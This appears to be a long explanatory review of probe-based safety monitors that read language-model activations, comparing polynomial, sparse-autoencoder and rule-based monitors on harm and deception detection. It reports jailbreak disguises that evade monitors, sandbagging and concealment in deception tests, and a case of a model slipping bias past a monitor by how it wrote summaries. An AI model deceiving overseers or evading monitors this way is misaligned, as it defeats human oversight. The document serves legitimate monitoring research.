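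The team trains the terms in order and freezes each group before adding the next, so an operator can stop after any group and still have a working probe. The operator can use only the linear part for easy prompts and add the pairs, triples and so on for doubtful ones. This gives accuracy close to that of the whole polynomial for little more computation than a linear probe needs.

Oldfield and colleagues tested the probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many deliberate attempts to fool a safety system. They report F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags:

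F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The neural probes had about as many parameters as the polynomial ones.

| Monitored model | Linear | Neural | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear and neural probes on all four models, but by an average of only 0.9 and 0.3 points, respectively. On Llama, a simpler probe that uses only products of pairs scored even higher, at 84.78.

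Some of the polynomial probe's lead also depends on the choice of layer. The table's results come from a choice of two layers for each probe. When the team tried six layers of Llama-3.2-3B, both the linear and the polynomial probe did best on validation data at layer 12. They scored 84.62 and 84.78 on the test set there, which reduced the polynomial probe's lead on that model from 1.24 points to 0.16. A developer could get most of the improvement by moving the linear probe to a better layer.

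All these differences are small compared with the drop from validation to test data. On Gemma, the linear probe fell from 97.83 to 88.03 and the polynomial probe from 98.34 to 88.86.

The extra terms helped more on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. The linear Gemma probe flagged 12.5% of the harmless messages, a neural probe 10.1% and the polynomial probe 8.0%. The polynomial probe also caught slightly more of the toxic messages than the linear probe did. Some of the false alarms reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. For example, the polynomial and neural probes both flagged a request for "an interesting love story where the girl dies". Within WildGuardMix, the extra terms raised accuracy by almost ten points over the linear probe on prompts about private information and on prompts about social stereotypes. An average gain of one point can therefore include a much larger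 gain on a kind of harm that a developer cares about.

### An exact account of unnamed numbers

Oldfield and colleagues describe their probe as more interpretable than a neural one because it shows exactly how much each combination of values contributed to a score. For the pair i and j, the contribution is

cᵢⱼ = 2wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

The 2 is there because the pair appears in the sum twice, once in each order.

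Their example is a request for instructions for making a nuclear bomb. Using single values and pairs, the probe gives the request a score of 18.11, which marks it as clearly harmful. The pairs that contributed most were value 4830 with value 2483 and value 4830 with value 4916, which each added 0.005. Value 4830 with value 1960 subtracted 0.002.

The calculation is correct, and it describes the probe itself rather than an imitation of it, so Rudin's main objection to explanations of opaque models doesn't apply. But an engineer would learn almost nothing from it, because there are 14 million pairs and the largest accounts for about 0.03% of the score. The published example also omits products of three, four and five values, although the F1 scores in the table include them.

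Spanioli and David point out that single activation values rarely correspond to recognisable concepts, so a longer list would not help. An engineer who learns that activations 4830 and 2483 were both high can't tell whether the probe responded to the mention of a bomb, the request for instructions or the imperative tone, so they can't predict how it will respond to a history student's question about the Manhattan Project. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations "lack obvious legibility to humans" and suggest applying polynomials to features from sparse autoencoders instead.

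A linear probe already offers the same kind of exact breakdown, with far fewer terms. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) compares matched pairs of safe and unsafe agent transcripts and divides the difference between a linear probe's scores into 2,560 contributions, one per activation value, which add up exactly to that difference. These values also have no labels to show what each one represents.

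The polynomial also makes it harder to tell which part of the text mattered. A linear probe's score on an average activation vector is the average of its scores on the individual tokens, so each token has a definite share. The polynomial multiplies pairs of averaged values, so in a ten-token prompt each product combines 100 pairs of tokens. The contribution of 0.005 may come partly from value 4830 on one word and value 2483 on another.

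### Which part costs legibility

Changing the aggregation costs little or no legibility. It can even help, since a probe that takes the maximum over windows can show a reviewer the ten tokens that set off the alarm, while a mean over 900,000 tokens can't point to anything so specific. (Each token's activations also reflect the text before it, so the highlighted passage may show where the harm became apparent rather than which words were responsible.)

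Google's neural layers reduce legibility somewhat more. Because they process each token separately, the probe can still show which tokens scored high, but the developer can no longer divide each token's score exactly among its activation values. This is a small loss, since nobody knows what those values stand for. A retrained final layer reduces legibility the most, because it combines information from the whole prompt internally and returns only a judgement.

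Alfano and colleagues compared their monitor, which has a memory, with a neural probe that has none and with an attention probe. The three were similarly good at deciding whether a whole session contained misuse. On single requests from an outside test, their AUROCs over false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5, were 0.867, 0.866 and 0.873. The monitor with memory was better at finding which part of a session was harmful, which made it the most useful for showing a reviewer where to look, even though its calculations are the hardest to follow. Its advantage over the probe without memory in finding the harmful part grew as the training set increased from 10,000 labelled chunks to about a million.

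In these studies, choosing a better aggregation cut the miss rate on long prompts by up to 97 percentage points, but usually raised false alarms until the developer also smoothed the scores. Neural layers and products of activations typically added between zero and a few points over a well-tuned linear probe, and more on some kinds of harm. Retraining a whole layer added more. A developer who wants a simpler probe should therefore improve its aggregation, layer and tuning before concluding that a linear one isn't accurate enough. The resulting probe would be easier to analyse than a neural one, but still not legible.

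## What monitors built from named features give up and reveal

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to turn unnamed activation values into features that people can name. A monitor built on such features could show that a message scored high for "nerve agents" and "avoiding detection", and a policy specialist could say whether those were good reasons to flag it. People could understand the monitor's inputs, as Rudin's argument for readable models requires. But this readability would not justify missing many attacks that an ordinary probe catches.

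### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE learns from activations alone, so nobody has to label them. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = φ(Ax + a)

x̂ = Bz + b

Here A, a, B and b are learned numbers, and φ is a function that sets weak features to zero. Each column of B is one feature's direction in activation space. The rebuilt vector x̂ is therefore b plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. One common training method minimises

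‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first part penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises using many features to make it.

In an invented example, x is (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), b is zero and two features are active. The first has direction (0.9, 0, 0.2) and strength 2, and the second has direction (0.1, 0.9, 0) and strength 1. Multiplied by their strengths, the directions add up to (1.9, 0.9, 0.4), so each value is off by 0.1 and the squared error is 0.03. If λ is 0.01, the two active features add 0.02, which makes the total penalty 0.05. A third active feature would be worth using only if it lowered the squared error by more than 0.01.

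Other SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing of OpenAI used one of these in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. Their SAE had about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active on each token, and was trained on more than 140 billion tokens.

Training produces numbered features without names. To name a feature, a program collects the passages on which it is most active, and a language model describes what they have in common. Researchers can test the description by having a language model predict from it how active the feature will be on other passages. The description's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

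Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that an average of these scores can mislead. Suppose an SAE has 990 features that score 0.9 but are each active on one token in 10,000, and ten features that score 0.1 and are each active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.89. Weighting each score by how often its feature is active gives 0.12, which is closer to what a person would find when reading the features active on a typical token.

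### A probe with twenty inputs

A sparse probe uses only a few of an SAE's features. The usual way to choose them is to compare each feature's average strength in the two groups of training examples:

dᵢ = |mean of zᵢ over harmful examples − mean of zᵢ over harmless examples|

Researchers keep the k features with the largest differences and train a linear probe on their strengths.

For instance, a feature for weapons might average 1.4 on harmful prompts and 0.1 on harmless ones, while a feature for question marks might average 0 on harmful prompts and 0.9 on harmless ones. With differences of 1.3 and 0.9, both could make the shortlist, although question marks have nothing to do with harm. A person could find the question-mark feature by reading the list, but in an ordinary probe it would be hidden among thousands of weights.

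The feature names play no part in the monitor's calculation. Each feature's strength is a weighted sum of raw activation values with a cutoff, so a feature is much like a linear probe. In a model with 4,096 values per vector, a 20-feature probe relies on 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 encoder weights that nobody can interpret. People can ignore those weights only if the 20 names are accurate.

### Harmful requests in new disguises

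Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar data. They reasoned that a probe with a few meaningful inputs would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns than one with thousands of unnamed inputs. To test this, they trained both kinds to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. The team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, such as a role-play scene or a string of characters that tends to stop models refusing. They also turned some dangerous requests into harmless prompts, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless transformations not in the training set, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capital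 letters.

The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. About 20 features together fit it and also did well on unseen examples of the familiar kind. But they did distinctly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

One possible reason was that the SAEs had been trained on ordinary text and so had few features for chatbot conversations. The team tried both training new SAEs entirely on chat data and retraining the existing ones on it. The two approaches worked about equally well, and retraining closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

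The linear probe's near-perfect result doesn't imply near-perfect monitoring. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested linear probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also didn't carry over to another, a problem that AUROC doesn't detect. The DeepMind test shows that a linear probe beat the sparse ones on the prompts it used, but it is much weaker evidence of how either kind would perform in live traffic.

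### One hundred and thirteen datasets

A single task might simply suit one method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to identifying text written by ChatGPT. (Two of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind test, so the studies aren't fully independent.)

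They tested whether adding an SAE probe would help a developer who already had five ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. With plenty of clean, balanced training data, the SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average test result. This can happen because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck.

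They then made the training data worse, in the hope that meaningful inputs would help more when there was less to learn from:

- **Data scarcity.** The training sets ranged from 1,024 examples down to two. The SAE option brought no average improvement at any size.
- **Class imbalance.** The share of positive examples ranged from 5% to 95%, again with no average improvement.
- **Label noise.** The team flipped up to half of the labels. Since this also corrupted the validation labels, they compared a 128-feature SAE probe directly with ordinary logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better on average.
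- **Covariate shift.** On eight tasks, the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. Ordinary logistic regression generally held up better.

One of the translated tasks, detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", shows how a well-named feature can fail. One feature seemed to respond to exactly that phrase. On its own, it had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. When the team tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was less active in all of them than in English, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Someone reading the name "mentions of living rooms" would have had no reason to expect this.

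The SAE probes did no better as the SAEs themselves improved. Kantamneni and colleagues tried eight designs published over about 14 months and found a slight upward trend, but it wasn't statistically significant.

### Faults in the training data

The features were more useful for finding flaws in the data. Among the features that best separated Smith and colleagues' harmful and harmless training prompts was one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, because every harmful prompt was an instruction. The datasets also differed in other formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe trained on these prompts could have scored well by learning punctuation and then failed on a harmful request phrased as a question.

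The team removed the formatting differences before running the comparison above. This also helped the ordinary linear probe, so part of its success on new data may be due to the features it was compared with. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes unless they had also read the prompts by hand.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the most useful features responded to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT passages were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. In another dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, they noticed that a feature for bad grammar often conflicted with the labels and was usually right when it did. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted 25% of the labels.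 In an earlier check, native English speakers had disagreed with 13%.

But an ordinary probe could expose both faults. When the team ran the human-or-ChatGPT probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it scored highest mostly on punctuation. Most of the sentences on which logistic regression disagreed with the grammar labels were mislabelled. The SAE's main advantage was convenience, since public websites already describe its features and a list of separate features can reveal several faults at once.

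On the mislabelled sentences, the grammar feature was right more often than an SAE probe that used 128 features, which was right considerably more often than logistic regression. The grammar feature probably did better because it came from unlabelled text, so it could not learn the labellers' mistakes. On the whole test set, however, the three did about equally well.

A developer can therefore use named features to inspect a dataset and then deploy an ordinary probe. The SAE can come from a different model than the monitored one. Smith and colleagues suggest using a smaller open model with existing SAEs, since the fault is in the data and any model run on the data may reveal it. This approach would not reduce accuracy, though the deployed monitor would be no more legible.

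### Personal data in English and Japanese

The most favourable result for SAE probes comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. To protect customers' privacy, the team trained the detectors on invented messages and tested them on real ones.

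The detectors read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside Rakuten's main model only to check messages. On real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal data than an ordinary activation probe or the attention probes did. The probes differed less on invented messages like those in training. The SAE probe also did better when Goodfire deliberately corrupted some training labels, and Rakuten then deployed it.

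This surprised Goodfire, which suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The change from invented to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies, and much of the text was in Japanese, which the model handles less well. On English alone, the ordinary activation probe did better. The SAE also had only 32,768 features, or eight per activation value, while SAEs in earlier work mostly had about 32 per value. Larger SAEs are more likely to split a broad concept into many narrow features, like the one for "living room" in English.

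Goodfire also trained a small text model for the same task. It was as accurate as the SAE probe, the best activation monitor in the test, when a detector had to mark the exact boundaries of a name or address. It was more accurate than the probe when marking half of the name or address was enough.

It's also unclear how legible the deployed probe is. Goodfire calls the probe's features "very interpretable" but doesn't report testing this. The probe combines them using a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each token. Named features make each branch easier to understand, but a person would still have to follow many trees to explain one classification.

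### Pooling and prompting

Tillman and Mossing also found that, with enough training data, SAE probes beat an ordinary linear probe at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. Their probes took the maximum strength of each feature across all the tokens and used the 1,000 features that best separated the two classes. For harassment, as few as ten features were competitive.

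But the ordinary probe read only the last token, so the comparison mixes the benefit of named features with that of reading the whole passage. Kantamneni and colleagues separated these effects on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that took the maximum over all tokens beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. When the team added an attention probe, which also reads every token, to the comparison, the SAE probes won 8.7% of the time.

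Tillman and Mossing found prompted probing to be a stronger alternative. In this method, an ordinary probe reads the activations after an added question, as in Cunningham and colleagues' 2025 comparison. It needed less training data than the SAE probe. They also tested both methods after a change of language or format, for example by training on English and testing on other languages. At the same accuracy on familiar data, prompted probes did as well as ordinary ones or better in all four tests, while SAE probes did worse in two. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes mainly where running the model on an extra question isn't practical.

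### Reading an agent before it acts

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) accept lower accuracy in exchange for named features. They work at the bank Barclays, where an agent might mistakenly place a trade or send a client an instruction. They trained probes to predict, just before an agent's next step, whether it needs a tool and how risky the tool call would be. The "familiar" columns below show accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The "new" columns show how often the probes agreed with the correct labels on a separate benchmark.

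| Prediction and model | Ordinary, familiar | SAE, familiar | Ordinary, new | SAE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, GPT-OSS 20B | 81.8% | 75.3% | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Tool needed, Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| Risk level, GPT-OSS 20B | 94.0% | 90.3% | 52.2% | 46.6% |
| Risk level, Gemma 3 27B | 96.3% | 88.5% | 52.9% | 43.7% |

The SAE probes lost 3.7 to 9.6 percentage points on familiar data. On the new benchmark, they were ahead in one of the four comparisons.

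The risk results are weaker than they look. On the familiar data for GPT-OSS, 89% of the tool calls were low-risk, so a monitor that called everything low-risk would have scored almost as well as the SAE probe. The SAE probe rated 17 of the 69 high-risk calls (25%) as low-risk, while the ordinary probe, on a slightly different set of rows, did so for 11 of 83 (13%). For a bank, the difference in missed high-risk calls probably matters more than overall accuracy.

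On Gemma, the leading risk features had names such as "usernames, passwords, authentication". Tatsat and Shater had assigned the risk levels using keywords in the names of tools, and the high-risk tools included ones for changing passwords and registering users. The features may therefore reflect how the team assigned risk levels rather than what makes an action dangerous. On a trading task from the new benchmark, the probe rated all five steps as high-risk, including two that only looked up information.

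Some of the other names are little help. The top features for whether GPT-OSS needed a tool included "legal and formal language", and one of its top risk features was "motivation / overcoming challenges". The tool-need probe also used too many features to read, 200 on GPT-OSS and 2,000 on Gemma. In a small test on ten steps per model, removing the top ten features changed four decisions on GPT-OSS, but removing the top 200 changed only one on Gemma. Reading the names of Gemma's top 200 features would therefore still not show what most of its decisions depended on.

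*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) tried to separate harmless prompts from harmful ones that Gemma-2-2B refuses. A probe on 50 SAE features had an AUROC of 0.657. This rose to 0.788 when the probe received three numbers for each feature instead of one, a method meant to reveal safety features that the model had suppressed. A single "refusal direction", used for comparison, reached only 0.546, but it is not a trained linear probe, so this doesn't overturn the earlier results.

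*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used features to make a model resist jailbreaks, but chose them without using their names because automatic naming isn't reliable enough. Manual inspection of 25 of the chosen features on Llama-3.1-8B showed that many were less active when a harmful request came with a jailbreak. The study still found individual features hard to interpret as explanations of the model's behaviour.

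### Rules written over learned detectors

An SAE finds features, which people then name. With GAVEL, the system by Rozenfeld and colleagues whose rules people can edit without retraining, people first decide which elements a rule needs, such as "making a threat" or "taxation", and then train a detector to recognise them.

The published version has 23 elements. To train the detector for threats, the team had GPT-4.1 write a few hundred threatening sentences. They told the monitored model to revise each sentence while thinking about making threats, and recorded its activations as it wrote the revision. This worked better than just running the sentences through the model. The team then trained a small neural network to estimate the probability of each element from the activations.

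The rules combine these elements with "and" and "or". The formula for phishing, in which a scammer tricks people into clicking a link or revealing information, is

create content AND (click/enter OR provide/give OR personal information)

"Click/enter" and "provide/give" mean that the model's text directs someone to do those things. In the tests, the elements could appear anywhere in the conversation, not necessarily together. The table applies the formula to four invented requests, assuming the detector makes no mistakes.

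| Request | Create content | Click/enter | Provide/give | Personal information | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bank email linking to a login form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help finding the "reset password" button | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Charity newsletter with a "read more" link | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cover letter with the applicant's phone number | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

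Anyone who reads the formula can see that it is too broad, and a policy specialist could add a condition about deception. The election rule is also too broad because it flags any content about electoral politics, which would include a student's essay on voting systems.

Reading the rule also reveals a discrepancy that error rates would not show. Rozenfeld and colleagues give practitioners a second version of the phishing rule in simple code, which uses "grant" where the formula has "provide/give". Their list treats these as separate elements. "Grant" covers permission to use an account or device, and "provide" covers handing over information. An email that asked the victim only to approve remote access would trigger the code version but not the formula. Legibility makes this discrepancy possible to find, but only for someone who compares the readable version with the formula that runs.

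Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on Mistral-7B, an open model, using nine kinds of misuse. For each kind, they used 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on related topics. GAVEL's balanced accuracy averaged 96%, compared with 92% for a classifier trained on whole categories of misuse and 93% for Llama Guard 4, a text monitor from Meta. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations a monitor flags and the share of harmless ones it doesn't flag. GAVEL flagged at most 2% of the related harmless conversations in any category, while the category classifier flagged 35% of those related to phishing.

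That classifier was a weak baseline, however, because the team trained it only on harmful conversations. A developer would normally include harmless ones too, so that the classifier could learn the difference. GAVEL also lost its advantage on ordinary chat. It flagged 8.8% of one set of general conversations, compared with about 3% for the category classifier. On another set, GAVEL flagged 0.8% and the category classifier almost none. This may be partly because GAVEL's rules are broad, since people often ask chatbots to write things that contain links or personal details.

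GAVEL worked better on translated text than the "living room" feature did. Although its training sentences were in English, it caught 95% of phishing conversations in both English and Spanish, and 86% in Mandarin.

GAVEL's rules are legible but its detector isn't. If the tax scam rule fires, a reviewer can see which tokens the detector associated with a threat and which with a reference to taxes, and can check whether the text contains a threat. If it doesn't, the rule doesn't explain why the detector found one.

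The effect of the detector's errors also depends on the rule. If a rule joins three elements with "or", and the detector independently reports each one by mistake in 2% of harmless conversations, the rule will wrongly flag 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, of those conversations. If a rule joins three elements with "and", and the detector independently finds each one 95% of the time, the rule will catch only 0.95³, or about 86%, of the cases it describes. Adding conditions to make a rule more precise can therefore make it miss more attacks, even if every condition is sensible.

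### Where the accuracy goes

Wrong names can't explain why most SAE probes are less accurate than ordinary ones, because the probes don't use the names in their calculations. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, a single feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The wrong name made the probe misleading to read, but it could reduce accuracy only if someone acted on it, for example by deleting the feature because it seemed irrelevant.

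Missing features explain some of the gap. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations that the SAE had rebuilt using all its features. On the new jailbreaks and datasets, its AUROC was 0.048 lower than that of a probe on the original activations, so the chance that a harmless prompt outscored a harmful one was about one in 20 instead of less than one in 1,000. On familiar data, the AUROC was only 0.0018 lower.

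The formula for training an SAE suggests how this could happen. In the invented example, using another feature adds a penalty of 0.01, so the SAE will drop a faint signal that reduces the squared error by only 0.005, even if that signal is the best clue to a disguised attack. Better training might recover some of what current SAEs lose. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) attributes distortions in SAEs to a few extremely large activations. But retraining on chat data reduced the loss in the DeepMind test only from 0.048 to 0.039, although it closed about half the gap for the sparse probes. The retraining may have helped mainly by gathering the relevant information into fewer features.

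Some features exist but are too narrow or too easily suppressed. The "living room" feature detected the English phrase well but the idea poorly. If a jailbreak makes a feature for dangerous requests less active, a probe with 20 inputs has few others to use, while an ordinary probe can still use thousands of weaker clues. Kantamneni and colleagues removed features that a language model judged irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the probes had lost, so accidental patterns were probably not the main problem.

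The remaining possibility is that "harmful intent" is too varied to capture with one concept, or even a combination of 20. It covers poisoning, fraud and harassment, and what counts as harmful partly depends on a company's policy. Smith and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the gap along with faults in the SAEs, though they find it surprising that a linear probe generalises so well if the category is that arbitrary. If they are right, even a perfect SAE would need many features to match an ordinary probe on a broad category, and for harm in general the list would be too long for anyone to read. Short lists of features should then work best for narrow harms that people can already describe.

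## Whether legibility helps explain alarms and repair failures

If an AI agent reports that all its tests passed and a deception monitor flags the report, an investigator needs to know whether the model was trying to mislead someone or the report merely resembled the lies in the monitor's training data. In the first case the model may need retraining, and in the second the monitor needs fixing. A legible monitor should make it easier to tell which happened, because a person could see what triggered the flag. But investigators can also study an opaque monitor by reading the cases it flags and editing them to see how the score changes. Legibility is therefore worth a sacrifice here only if it works better than these methods.

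### What a probe can learn by itself

An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model represents whatever the probe detects, though people often assume it does. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed why in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they created a "control task" by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept in every sentence, such as "adverb" for "dog". ELMo couldn't have represented these labels, so a probe could learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

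Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two results selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% accurate on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A neural probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. This probe's high accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on the random ones. With ten hidden units, the neural probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 80.6% on the random ones.

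A misuse monitor could similarly learn to flag the word "sarin", even if the model never represented the request as dangerous. This would weaken any claim about how the model represented the request, but wouldn't change the monitor's measured detection rate. The developer should expect more misses when attackers use words that weren't in the training data.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they always give a word the same label, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English. The best strategy for a control task is pure memorisation, which makes it a strange comparison for a task that depends on context.

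A probe can pass this check and still have learned the wrong thing, which is a larger problem for monitors. Random labels measure only how much a probe can memorise. A probe that has learned a real pattern of the wrong kind, such as punctuation, would do badly on random labels and so look highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question.

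Research on whether models can tell that they are being tested shows how this might happen. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a probe for recognising test prompts had an AUROC of 0.816. Random control probes scored 0.517, and a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584, which seemed to rule out simple shortcuts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined a less simple shortcut, the format of the prompt. When the researchers rewrote ordinary user prompts in a benchmark format, such as a multiple-choice question, a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests because it had learned to recognise the format.

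### Sarcasm, actors and a Boeing spokesperson

Deception is hard to detect because a good lie looks like an honest answer. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, built the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They presented simple facts to Llama-3.3-70B as if the model had written them. Each fact appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction had preceded the fact.

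The team left out the last five tokens of each fact, so in both versions the probe might read only "The blue whale is the". Because the words were identical, the probe could use only what the instruction had changed inside the model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The probe also sometimes fired on completely honest answers.

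Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, investigated such false alarms by giving two of Apollo's probes text that resembled deception but wasn't meant to deceive anyone. In one test, the model sarcastically called the Mona Lisa an unknown masterpiece. In another, it played an actor rehearsing a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of the answers that involved sarcasm, games that call for wrong answers, counterfactuals or recited lines. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model paraphrased or translated a lie or spoke as an alien visiting Earth. When it spoke as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 4% of the answers and the other flagged 96%.

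These results show that the probes don't reliably detect an intention to deceive, but it's less clear what they do detect. The recited and translated lies came from the same collection, so the content of a lie can't fully explain the alarms. But the published examples of translation and paraphrase include harmless remarks before or after the lie, and these may have lowered the scores, which the probes averaged over the whole answer. In the published alien example, the model correctly names Russia as the largest country, so a low score is expected there. Gupta and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other probes or models.

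Gupta and colleagues found these false alarms by guessing which surface features might matter and writing examples that had those features without the deception, not by reading a probe's 8,192 weights. Natarajan and colleagues found other false alarms by reading individual cases. In one, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before its crashes. The model answered truthfully, but a probe trained with Apollo's instructions flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when a role calls for a lie.

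They had trained this probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and compared it with probes trained on 16 more specific pairs of instructions, each describing one kind of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. The table gives the AUROC on each test for Apollo's instructions and for the specific pair that did best on that test. The first test comes from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive answers by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025). Two others come from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie.

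| Test | Apollo's instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Liars' Bench, convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

A score of 0.374 is worse than chance, so on that test the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The scores in the right-hand column are too high, because the team chose each winning probe after seeing the test results. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721.

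Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content. But changing the instructions also changes the role the model is playing, and the false alarms Gupta and colleagues reported suggest that such probes partly detect role-play.

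### When nobody knows the right answer

To call an alarm false, researchers must know that the model wasn't deceiving anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. Behaviour can mislead without any intent to deceive, as when a stick insect fools predators. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

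Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which conveyed the bias without triggering the monitor. It might have planned this, or training might have given it a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think it's unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should fire in this case.

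Even a perfectly readable monitor wouldn't settle whether a model was scheming. Someone might learn that the monitor fired because of a feature named "concealment", but they would still have to vary the situation and see whether the model changed its behaviour as a schemer would.

### How much the original activations add

If a monitor relies on information found only in the computations that produced an answer, it should do worse when it reads activations from a different run. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Their models read anecdotes from people asking whether they had been in the wrong. Each model answered once without a hint and once with a hint, in which the user suggested an answer. When the second answer matched the hint, the monitor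 had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without it.

The monitor was a copy of the model with a small set of added weights that switched on only after the conversation had ended. It could read what the model had computed but couldn't change it. The team also trained monitors of the same design on activations from three altered versions of each conversation, while still asking about the original answer:

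- **Paraphrased.** Another model lightly reworded the user's message.
- **Serialised.** The same words appeared in a single message, with tags showing who had written what.
- **System prompt.** The same conversation followed a notice that it was a replay.

The table shows each monitor's AUROC. "Answer margin" is a simpler monitor that uses only one number from the original run, which measures how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer to the alternative. A weak preference suggests that the model would have answered differently without the hint.

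| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
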